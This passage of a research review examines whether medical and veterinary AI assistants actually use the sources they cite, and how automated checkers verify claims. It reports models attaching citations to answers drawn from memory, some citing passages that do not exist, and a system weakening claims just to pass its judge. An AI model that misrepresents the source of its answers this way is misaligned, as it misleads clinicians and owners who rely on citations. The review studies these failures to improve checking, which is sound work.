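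Pawlik and Deniziak conclude that requiring citations gave the most verifiable answers, but their main measure provides only limited evidence for this. It counts a sentence as unsupported if its wording isn't similar enough to any retrieved passage, and by that count 87% to 88% of sentences from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 remained unsupported even when citations were required. Similar wording is a poor test of support, as it was of accuracy for the goat farming assistant.

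The rule also had a drawback, because Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 sometimes answered from memory and cited passages that did not exist. If a model must cite something for every claim, it can't include a claim that the passages don't cover without giving a false citation. The prompt should therefore also allow the model to leave such a claim out or mark it as having no source.

Training may work better than instructions. *MedAgent-R1* compared a model trained only to reach the right answer with one also trained to cite evidence that backs its claims. Physicians reviewed 150 cited claims from each and found no support for 29.9% of the first model's claims and 5.2% of the second's. The sample deliberately included many suspicious claims, so these aren't typical error rates.

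### Audits of OpenEvidence

US physicians ask OpenEvidence, the assistant that did well on the neurology questions, more than a million questions a day. Several teams have audited it, but they measured different things.

OpenEvidence's record of citing real references is excellent. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. Most were recent and from high-impact journals. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, whereas 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were fabricated. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, also reports no fabricated citations, but adds that accuracy varied in complex cases. Lotan and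 colleagues state that they did not test whether the references supported the claims.

Other studies rated the answers themselves. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, who also wrote the paper, rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which tool had written each one. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 points on source quality.

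The main analysis used only physicians who had seen the answers with the citations removed, so its source-quality result is not a test of the citations. Half of the comparisons took about two minutes or less, which leaves little time to open a paper. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed only slightly more than chance on which was easier to verify (a kappa of 0.09). OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. The study is good evidence that physicians prefer OpenEvidence's answers, but it provides little evidence about whether the references support them.

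WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice on a health librarians' blog, describes a study in which five researchers from the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence questions about drug treatment and found inaccuracies in its summaries of the papers it cited. The notice gives no error rate, and neither do the other audits. So although clinicians can expect OpenEvidence's references to exist, they can't yet know how often those references support the claims attached to them.

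## Whether the model used the sources it cites

A post-rationalised citation is one that a model attaches to a claim it drew from memory, even though the cited source may support the claim. Suppose a vet asks for the labelled maintenance dose of meloxicam in cats. The model writes 0.05 mg/kg a day, a figure it learned in training, and cites the European label, which is among the retrieved passages and gives the same dose. The model would have written 0.05 even if the label had given a different dose.

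The vet gets the right dose this time. The habit becomes a problem when the label changes and the answer doesn't.

### Three conditions

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The system retrieved the document.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document influenced the statement.

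The paper's example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with two retrieved passages, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that only praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer might cite the nightlife passage because it contains the word "Berlin", and a careful reader would catch that. But the model might also cite the passage about the capital, and then its output would be identical to that of a model that got the answer from that passage.

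Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting passages afterwards. The passages they cite can't have influenced the answer, however well they support it.

Comparing an answer with its citations doesn't show whether the cited passages influenced the answer, because once a model has included a fact, it is more likely to cite a passage about it. To test this influence, researchers have to change the passages and run the model again. They have done this by planting words, editing values and removing whole passages.

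### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered real search-engine questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The team took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
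3. They added the phrase to the end of a different passage that gave no evidence for the claim.
4. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the doctored passage for that phrase.

The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. Among those answers, when the team had planted the phrase in a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time (116 of 936 cases). The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

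The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on trustworthy AI, repeats the figure as the share of post-rationalised citations in current systems. But the 57% is how often one model from 2024 cited a document doctored with phrases copied from its own answers, in the condition where it did so most often. Ordinary corpora don't contain such phrases, so the experiment didn't measure the share in current systems.

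The test also can't show that an answer came from memory. Command R+ may have taken the answer from the right passage and then picked its citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume adding a few words doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that they didn't examine its internal states to confirm this.

The test does show that a model can cite a source simply because it shares wording with the answer. That is worrying in a drug reference, where "0.05 mg/kg once daily" may appear in entries for several drugs and species.

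### A reproduction with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the planting test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then took the four consecutive words with the most letters in each cited sentence and added them to another of the five passages.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the article on Ledger was still in its input.

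Their main improvement was a control. A model might cite the doctored passage even without the planted words, so they subtracted the rate at which it did so:

rate caused by planting = rate with the words planted − rate without them

For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by construction, because removing the planted words restores the original input. For random passages, it was 0.2%. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of such a passage counts, the rate is 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, because the test selects passages that the model already cites. The effect of planting was 11 to 20 percentage points when only citations attached to the right sentence counted.

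They also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other teams had built these from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often each model cited a relevant passage only after the words were in it. The first three question sets use Wikipedia and the last uses web pages.

| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
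|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the original model's Wikipedia results at about one citation in seven, although the figure for QAMPARI was closer to one in eleven. None of the agents did clearly better than the model it came from. R-Search did slightly worse on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. The study could have detected a change of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

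On Natural Questions, which Wallat and colleagues also used, the rate for random passages was 10.8%, close to their 12%, but the rate for relevant passages was 14.0%, compared with their 57%. The citation rule may explain much of this gap. Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the doctored passage alongside the right one, whereas Qwen had to drop the right one to cite the doctored one. The models, planted phrases and scoring also differed.

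Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model citing the doctored passage could be following instructions rather than misreporting where its answer came from. They had told the models to answer only from the passages, and the doctored passage does contain words from the claim. This explanation is generous to the model in the Joker example, because the planted fragment breaks off before it names the role. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often the explanation applies.

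### Rewarding answers or evidence

Khan and Bhuyan turned off search and gave every model the same passages, so their result may not hold for agents that choose their own evidence. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested Search-R1 and ReSearch on questions that need several documents. It measured how well their reasoning reflected what they had retrieved, and the best version scored only 0.586.

*MedAgent-R1* provides the most relevant medical evidence. It compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that searches guidelines, drug databases and PubMed. The first was trained only on worked examples. The second was then also trained with rewards for correct answers. The third was trained like the second, except that a correct answer was rewarded only if an automated checker found that every claim in the model's evidence summary cited a passage that supported it.

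To test whether the models used the evidence they retrieved, the team replaced all of it with passages retrieved for other questions or with a notice that the search had found nothing.

| Training | Correct, real evidence | Correct, irrelevant evidence | Correct, no evidence | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% | 16.5% |
| Plus reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
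| Plus reward for correct, supported answers | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% | 4.7% |

When given irrelevant evidence, the model rewarded only for correct answers lost about 5 points, while the model rewarded for supported answers lost about 17. Most of the first model's correct answers therefore didn't depend on what it had retrieved. It also left almost a third of its claims uncited or unsupported. The drops are approximate because the scores with real evidence match the averages on the full benchmarks, while the other scores come from a sample of 800 questions.

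This doesn't necessarily contradict Khan and Bhuyan's finding that rewarding models for correct answers didn't change how they cited, because the two studies measured different things. *MedAgent-R1* counted claims that the cited passage didn't support, in models that ran their own searches. Khan and Bhuyan gave models a fixed set of passages and counted the citations that moved to a doctored one.

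Relying on evidence can also make a model less accurate when the retrieved passages are irrelevant. With such passages, the model trained on supported answers got 58.5% right, while the model rewarded only for correct answers got 69.4%. A clinic with a poor search tool might therefore get more correct answers from the second model, which ignores the passages, but its citations would be much weaker evidence that it used the sources.

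The swap shows that the retrieved evidence as a whole affected the answers, but not that each cited passage affected the claim next to it. The paper acknowledges that its training can enforce that cited passages support the claims, but not that they influenced what the model wrote.

### Editing the value

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested individual claims more directly. They adapted the standard test for knowledge conflicts, changing every copy of a value, usually a year, that the model may have taken from the passages. If the model then repeated the original value, which was no longer in its input, it had used its memory.

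When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of them. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, it gave that absurd date as its answer, but with a faithful citation.

The team asked each of six models 800 questions. The table covers only answers that gave one of the two values. It shows how often each model kept the original value, and how often it cited a source when it did and when it didn't.

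| Model | Kept the value from memory | Cited a source when using memory | Cited a source when using passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the retrieved passages, so a citation is almost no evidence of where a value came from.

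How often the models kept the original value depended on the size of the edit. Most edits moved the year by 18 to 40 years. When edits moved it by only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. Abbas and colleagues consider these lower rates fairer, because it is reasonable for a model to reject an impossible date. The rate also depended on the prompt, with Qwen2.5-7B keeping the original value 5.4% of the time when the prompt had no example answers and 12.6% when it had four.

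An error in the first version of the test roughly doubled the rates for some models. The team edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the right year. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 18.7% before the fix and 8.2% after.

In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the value from the passages and the one from its training, and warned that the source looked wrong. This is better than either following the passages or ignoring them, and the other five models almost never did it. The table counts these answers as following the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

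Larger Qwen models kept a remembered value more often, but this trend shouldn't be assumed to hold for the largest commercial models. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always adopted a false sentence that they saw before answering, so they may keep a remembered value less often than these small models do. Nobody has run the editing test on the largest commercial models or on a clinical assistant.

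The test also can't fully determine whether an answer came from the model's memory or the passage when the two agree, as they usually do. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, and followed the edited passages for 191 of those. The passages could clearly override its memory, but with unedited passages, either source alone would have been enough to produce the original answer.

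### Why support checks miss it

Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify which answers came from memory without editing anything and asking again. They used four models that judge whether a passage supports a claim, and scored how often each one ranked a claim from a passage above a claim from memory. Random guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.415 to 0.579, excluding those for the smallest Qwen model, which had only six claims from memory.

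They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, so the post-rationalised citation supports the claim. That reasoning is sound for ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their result, because the edited passages no longer agreed with the remembered value. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claimed value. The main checker still rated these claims as better supported than those that followed the passages. It had missed a changed date, which a program that searched the cited passage for the number would have caught.

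Another method compares the probability the model assigns to a value with and without the passages. If "1037" was already likely without them, it probably came from memory. This method worked better, with an average score of 0.79, but it detects what the model has learned rather than what it used. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory, so most warnings would have been false alarms. Such warnings would be worthwhile only if missing a claim that came from memory were clearly worse than sending a reader to check a sound one.

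### Removing passages

The most intuitive test of influence is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a score of this kind:

influence of a passage = probability of the claim with the passage − probability without it

This test can miss a source's influence when the evidence overlaps. If the AAFP summary and the dvm360 article both allow cautious use of meloxicam in stable kidney disease, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used both. In *Cited but Unused*, removing one passage at a time was only slightly to moderately better than guessing at identifying which claims came from the model's memory (0.54 to 0.67).

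*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that runs the test automatically. The system removes each of ten passages in turn, has a small model answer again, and scores how much the wording and citations change. In the one example described in detail, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two right documents, but according to the test, only one of them had a strong influence, as did seven passages the model hadn't cited.

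This is weak evidence that the passages a model cites can differ from those that influence its answer. It is a single example, because Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal test in their main run of 7,405 questions to save computing time. The average influence score was also 0.97 out of 1, which means no passage can have scored below about 0.65. Removing almost any passage changed nearly all of the output, so the "weak" citation scored low only relative to the others, and the scores may mostly reflect how unstable the small model's wording was.

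### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts that produce citations. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether it became more or less likely to open a citation bracket.

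In one test, they asked the model for the capital of Uganda and gave it a document stating that Kampala is the capital. In the model's early layers, the internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question indicated that the same name had appeared in the document. Copying that state from one run to another was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the pair had expected. They conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and that it can happen alongside answering rather than depend on the answer.

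If this holds more widely, a model might cite a passage because it shares "meloxicam" and "cat" with the question, even if the model took nothing from the passage. This would also explain why planting a few words works so well.

Van Dort and Heuss could also make the model cite more or less often. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were right. Weakening them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. A developer could therefore make a model cite more without making it use its sources more. But they studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and didn't trace how it produces its answers, so they haven't shown that answering and citing are separate.

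Using memory isn't always a bad sign, though. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied two Llama models as they wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. Activity in the layers that mainly supply learned facts was stronger when a citation was correct than when the cited document didn't support the claim. They think memory may help by confirming what the model reads. If so, a claim can come from both memory and the document, and it may not be clear which one the model used.

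### Is support good enough?

When a competent reader checks a single claim, what matters is whether the cited passage supports it, not whether the model used the passage. Doctors also write from memory and look up the reference afterwards. A vet who opens the European label and finds 0.05 mg/kg has good grounds to trust the figure, however the model produced it. An answer that did draw on its source can still be false, as in the 1967 iPhone example.

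Checking that a cited passage supports a claim is less useful for finding out how the model chose the passage. If the model takes from its training the claim that kidney disease rules out meloxicam, then searches for a passage that agrees, it will find the European label and may leave out the feline guidelines. Every sentence in the answer will have support, but that support is weak evidence for the claim because the model selected the passage for agreeing with it.

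Changing a guideline is a harder test of whether a model uses its sources. Suppose the feline guidelines lowered the top of their daily dose range from 0.05 to 0.03 mg/kg. Before the change, a model that answers from the retrieved guidelines and one that answers from its training give the same answer with the same citation, so checking whether the source supports the answer can't distinguish them. After the developer updates the corpus, the first model gives 0.03, while the second still gives 0.05 and cites the new guidelines.

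A support check that compares the numbers would catch that error. But if the old version is still in the corpus, the model can cite it and pass the check. A model that faithfully used the old version would make the same mistake, so in that case the remedy is to remove or label old documents. The advantage of testing influence is that it can show, before any guideline changes, whether updating the documents will update the answers.

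Faithfulness matters for a different reason when users can't check a claim themselves. The cat's owner may not be able to get or understand a veterinary paper. Wallat and colleagues argue that in medicine and law, even judging whether a document supports a statement can take expertise. For the owner, the citation is mostly an assurance that the advice came from the paper. If the advice came from the model's memory, that assurance is false, and the owner can't tell.

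Even with proof that the model used the paper, the owner wouldn't know whether it had interpreted the paper correctly. It would help the owner most if a vet or a reliable checker confirmed that the paper supports the advice. Testing whether the paper influenced the answer is also worthwhile, but it can't replace that check.

Developers can test whether a cited source influences the assistant's answer, even without access to the model's internals. They can change one dose in a test copy of a hospital's protocol to a plausible nearby value, including in any titles and summaries, and then ask the assistant for that dose. If the assistant cites the protocol but still gives the old dose, its users may also miss the next real change to the protocol.

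## Checking an answer against its sources before it is shown

Clinics can't ask an expert to review every answer before a clinician reads it, so some assistants run an automatic check first. The usual method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Software collects passages for each claim, either those that the answer cites or new ones from a fresh search.
3. A second model, or the same one with a new prompt, judges whether the passages support the claim.
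4. The software corrects each failed claim, flags it for the reader or withholds it.

SourceCheckup used the first three steps to grade chatbots after they had answered. Running these steps before an answer is shown takes time and money, but it lets the software act on the results. *VerifAI* (2026), an open-source search engine for biomedical questions, compares each claim with the PubMed abstract it cites and labels the pair "support", "contradict" or "no evidence".

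Suppose the assistant writes "Cats with kidney disease can take meloxicam long term" and cites the feline guidelines. The judge should fail this claim because it leaves out the word "stable". The software could then add the missing condition or put a warning next to the sentence. Deleting the sentence would be a poor choice because it would leave the vet with only the European label's ban.

### Splitting the answer

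Short claims are easier to judge, but splitting an answer into them can change its meaning. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen", "may cause" and "GI bleeding". This format has no obvious place for a condition like "if the kidney disease is stable".

*VetScore*, which describes a checker for veterinary answers, examined 120 pieces of text that a model had split into claims and found problems in 11, most of them minor. One answer had linked early death to the combination of advanced age and a structural brain lesion. The model split this into three claims, including one that blamed age alone and one that blamed the lesion alone.

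Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide bad reasoning. For example, a judge could accept both halves of "This cat can stay on meloxicam because the European label lists it for chronic pain," since the guidelines allow cautious use and the label does list chronic pain. The reasoning is still wrong, because the same label excludes cats with impaired kidney function.

In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested larger units that keep a conclusion together with its reasons and conditions. They took 5,755 small claims from 276 medical answers, each claim already marked true or false by physicians, and grouped them by hand into 2,524 units. Models then judged the claims or the units without access to documents. The team scored the models only on false statements, combining the share of "false" verdicts that were right with the share of false statements the models found.

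GPT-5.4 scored 0.321 on small claims and 0.431 on grouped ones. Llama-3.3-70B barely improved with hand-made groups (0.316 to 0.331) and fell to 0.235 with software-made ones. A developer should therefore choose the claim size and the judge together. Even the best of these scores is low, so the judge is a bigger problem than how the claims are split.

### VetScore

Most checkers count a wrong drug dose and a wrong publication year equally, but *VetScore* weights claims by the harm they could do. Its developers work at Charles University and at PrimVeterinary, a company that runs a question-answering service for vets.

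The study used 67 questions based on real queries to that service, such as whether long-term NSAIDs are safe for cats with osteoarthritis. For each question, a search returned up to ten open-access articles, and a filter removed any that another model rated irrelevant. Six models then wrote answers and had to follow every factual claim with a word-for-word excerpt from an article. The answers came from a simple test system, so the results don't describe PrimVeterinary's product.

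Software first checked whether the excerpts were real. The team then sampled three segments, each roughly a sentence with its citations, from every answer and dropped any segment without a valid excerpt. That left 1,022 segments containing 4,068 claims. Three experts judged whether the excerpts supported each claim. At least one was a vet with three or more years in practice, and the others were mostly veterinary students and recent graduates.

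| Model | Excerpts that exactly matched the cited lines | Excerpts found anywhere in the article, allowing cuts | Support for claims, as rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 96.5% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 90.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 89.4% | 45.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 59.5% | 36.4% |

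Gemini copied excerpts most accurately, but they backed only 56% of its claims. Most of the unmatched excerpts were fair paraphrases or differed from the source only in formatting, but Mistral made up more than 14% of its excerpts. The last column overstates Mistral's performance because the experts saw only segments with a valid excerpt.

Short excerpts may explain part of the low support. The excerpts averaged 128 characters, about the length of a short sentence, and the experts had only these and the articles' titles to judge from. Many of the missing facts may have been elsewhere in the article, as they were when models quoted heart guidelines too briefly.

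### Weighting claims by harm

In a separate task, experts rated how much harm each claim could do if it was wrong and a vet acted on it. They ignored whether the claim was correct. A claim about a drug dose gets 5, a first-line treatment 4, a response rate 3, the way a drug works 2, and the name of a statistical test 1.

The rating also depends on nearby claims. "The maximum dose tested was 8 mg/kg" is rated only 1 on its own, because it describes a study. If the next claim is that no adverse effects were seen at any dose, the rating rises to 4, because together the two claims suggest a safe upper limit.

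*VetScore* then combines the two judgements:

harm weight = harm rating to the power 2.426

score = 1 − (harm weight of unsupported claims ÷ harm weight of all claims)

The developers chose the exponent so that if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half of the total weight. Suppose a segment about the cat contains three claims and its excerpt leaves out the dose:

| Claim | Harm rating | Harm weight | Does the excerpt back it? |
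|---|---|---|---|
| The maintenance dose is 0.05 mg/kg a day. | 5 | 49.6 | No |
| Meloxicam blocks the production of prostaglandins. | 2 | 5.4 | Yes |
| CKD stands for chronic kidney disease. | 1 | 1.0 | Yes |

The weights add up to 56.0, and the unsupported claim accounts for 49.6 of that, so the score is 1 − 49.6 ÷ 56.0, or about 0.11. A simple count would give 0.67, because two of the three claims have support. If only the abbreviation lacked support, the score would be 0.98.

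In short segments, the score may not reflect how harmful an error is. A segment whose only claim is unsupported scores 0, whether that claim is a dose or an abbreviation. The developers therefore also calculate an absolute penalty, which is the sum of the unsupported claims' harm weights, not divided by the total. This penalty would be 49.6 for the dose and 1 for the abbreviation, so it is more useful for deciding what to show a vet.

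### How well the judges agree with experts

The team tested 12 language models as judges by comparing their verdicts with the experts'. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached a correlation of 0.80 on whether excerpts supported claims, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Its correlation for the overall score was also up to 0.80. When models had to produce the overall score in one step, without splitting the text, none reached a correlation above 0.49.

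Medical training didn't make models better judges. On support, Baichuan-M3 scored 0.56 and MedGemma 27B scored 0.45, while the general-purpose Gemma 4 31B scored 0.74. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team ran a compressed version of Baichuan and Google built MedGemma on an older Gemma. Still, these results give developers no reason to assume that a medical model is the safer choice. The weaker judges were mostly too lenient. Four of them marked only about 20% of claims as unsupported, while the experts marked almost half.

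A judge can make many individual mistakes despite a high correlation, so its flags are a more practical test. The team counted a segment as high-risk if it had an unsupported claim with a harm rating of about 4 or more. Gemini 3.6 Flash found 80% of the segments that the experts considered high-risk. Of the 401 segments it flagged, 141 were false alarms. In 72% of these false alarms, the experts agreed that the claims lacked support but thought them less dangerous. Such a flag would waste some of a vet's time but would still identify a claim that lacked support. Without harm ratings, more than half of every judge's flags were false alarms.

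The experts agreed only moderately about harm. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.467 for harm and 0.623 for support. Some experts were consistently stricter than others, so the team used a statistical model to adjust for this. The adjustment makes the average ratings more stable, but it can't determine how strict a rater should be. A clinic that uses such a score should probably set its own ratings for the claims it cares about most, such as doses and contraindications.

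### Correcting the answer

*VetScore* doesn't change the answers it checks. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested a system that does. An "atomic fact" is the smallest statement that someone can check on its own. The system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o answers a question from seven guideline passages.
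2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, usually about seven.
3. It searches for seven new passages for each fact and labels the fact true or false. The question also counts as a source, so that a patient's age doesn't fail merely because no guideline mentions it.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

The team tuned the system on 50 questions about prostate cancer and then tested it on three other sets.

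| Questions | False facts found | "False" labels that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a tumour board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

On new questions, the check missed about half of the false facts. It still improved far more answers than it made worse, especially for the tumour-board cases, where no guideline passage contained a ready answer. The gain on those 40 cases is less certain because only one person, a member of the team, judged them. Four blinded physicians rated the prostate and breast cancer answers, where the improvement was only 10%.

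The abstract reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, which MedGemma 27B achieved on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions and 38%, 25% and 0% on the other three sets. Hallucinations made up at most about 2% of the facts in any of these sets, so each percentage is based on only a handful of cases.

Vladika and colleagues also showed how much a judge's results depend on its prompt. With no worked examples, 95% of the "false" labels were right, but the judge found only 44% of the false facts. With four examples, it found 78%, but only 61% of the labels were right. The team preferred the second version because the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms, though it didn't always do so. When MedGemma wrongly labelled a true fact as false, the rewriting turned it into a false one 44% of the time.

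The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone. On an automated test of how well answers follow guidelines, GPT-4o gained 1.1 points from fact-checking and 2.9 from self-refine, a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Fact-checking helped small models more than self-refine did. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, gained 4.4 points from fact-checking and 0.8 from self-refine. A hospital running a small model on its own computers may therefore benefit most from fact-checking. Self-refine also doesn't give the reader a source for each fact.

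### When the judge is wrong

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* reports an audit of the judge's verdicts, which most researchers studying such systems trust. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against European heart guidelines. The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini rejected on the first check, and a physician confirmed the real errors.

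Only 284 of the 606 rejected claims (47%) were wrong. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, which the judge had misread. Of the rest, 50 were right according to a different source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline.

The judge was also inconsistent. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors, about half of what three runs caught together. Repeating the check costs under two cents per answer, but each run can add false alarms.

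Rejecting a correct claim can make an answer worse if the system then rewrites the claim. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the judge still rejected in the final answers. In other cases, the model weakened a defensible claim until it passed the judge's check, which left the answer safe but less useful to a doctor.

The paper reports that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure covers only errors that the judge was still rejecting. To estimate how many errors the judge had accepted, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the team calculated that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. That would be roughly 450 of 14,274 claims, or about one for every four answers, although the plausible range runs from 95 to 963. The five errors that the physician found were all small, and a busy reader is unlikely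 to notice one like a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

A second judge can help find wrongly accepted claims. Accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 2% for the other accepted claims. The samples are small, but they suggest that when two judges disagree on a claim, it should go to a person rather than be rewritten by either model.

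### Checking against a large corpus

Heart guidelines are fairly easy to check answers against, because most questions have an answer in a known section. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested checkers that had to find their own evidence among 30.3 million passages from PubMed, textbooks and a clinical reference work. The answers being checked were about mental health and pregnancy care, and clinicians had marked the errors in them.

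With the best retriever, GPT-5.4 found only 26% of the errors in a subset that clinicians had double-checked. Also counting every claim without clear support as an error raised this to 56%, but then more than half of its warnings were wrong. Giving the model more time to reason didn't help, and replacing the corpus with a web search made the results worse.

Bad evidence probably caused much of this. Only 14.5% of the best retriever's passages met all of the team's criteria, such as covering the right patients and clearly confirming or contradicting the claim. Many passages are on the same topic as a claim but don't establish whether it is true. For example, the claim might give an adult dose of 400 mg while the passage gives 5 to 10 mg per kilogram, so the judge has to assume a body weight to compare them.

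Huang and colleagues conclude that the method has a fundamental limit for open-ended medical questions. That is a strong conclusion to draw mainly from one dataset in two specialties, but the result shows that a checker's "supported" label can mean very little when the checker has to search for its own evidence. Comparing a claim with the excerpt it cites is much easier, so success at that task doesn't show that the checker can find false claims.

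Experts don't always agree on the right verdict either. *Decide less, communicate more* (2026) studied how clinical experts check medical claims from social media. It found that many claims were too vague to match to a clinical trial and that true-or-false labels were inherently subjective, and it proposes treating fact-checking as a conversation with the user. For the cat, a checker could ask whether her kidney disease is stable before judging a claim about meloxicam.

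Another option is to withhold uncertain verdicts. Iqbal and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web and PubMed before judging statements, which barely changed its score (0.491 to 0.497). The score rose to 0.552 when they ignored verdicts with a stated confidence below 90%, but that left 39% of the statements without a verdict. An assistant should mark such statements as unchecked, or readers will assume they passed.

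### Errors that pass the check

*VetScore* acknowledges that even a perfect judge would miss omissions. Withholding unsupported claims can cause more omissions, because it removes true warnings with poor citations along with the errors.

A dose copied from a misprinted passage also passes the check. Checking against several sources may not be much safer than checking against one, because two papers can report the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how models that check medical claims give too much weight to such repeated evidence.

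Some claims are true in general but wrong for the patient. Iqbal and colleagues had annotators judge each statement both in general and for the specific patient, and the two verdicts differed for 124 of the 2,524 statements (4.9%). A checker needs the patient's details to catch such claims. It will also pass a post-rationalised citation, which the model attaches to a claim it made from memory, if the source agrees with that claim.

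Errors that a check misses may be more dangerous if users are told that the assistant checks its answers. Even without that assurance, physicians can rely on a model's wrong advice, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

### Relevance thresholds and verbatim quotations

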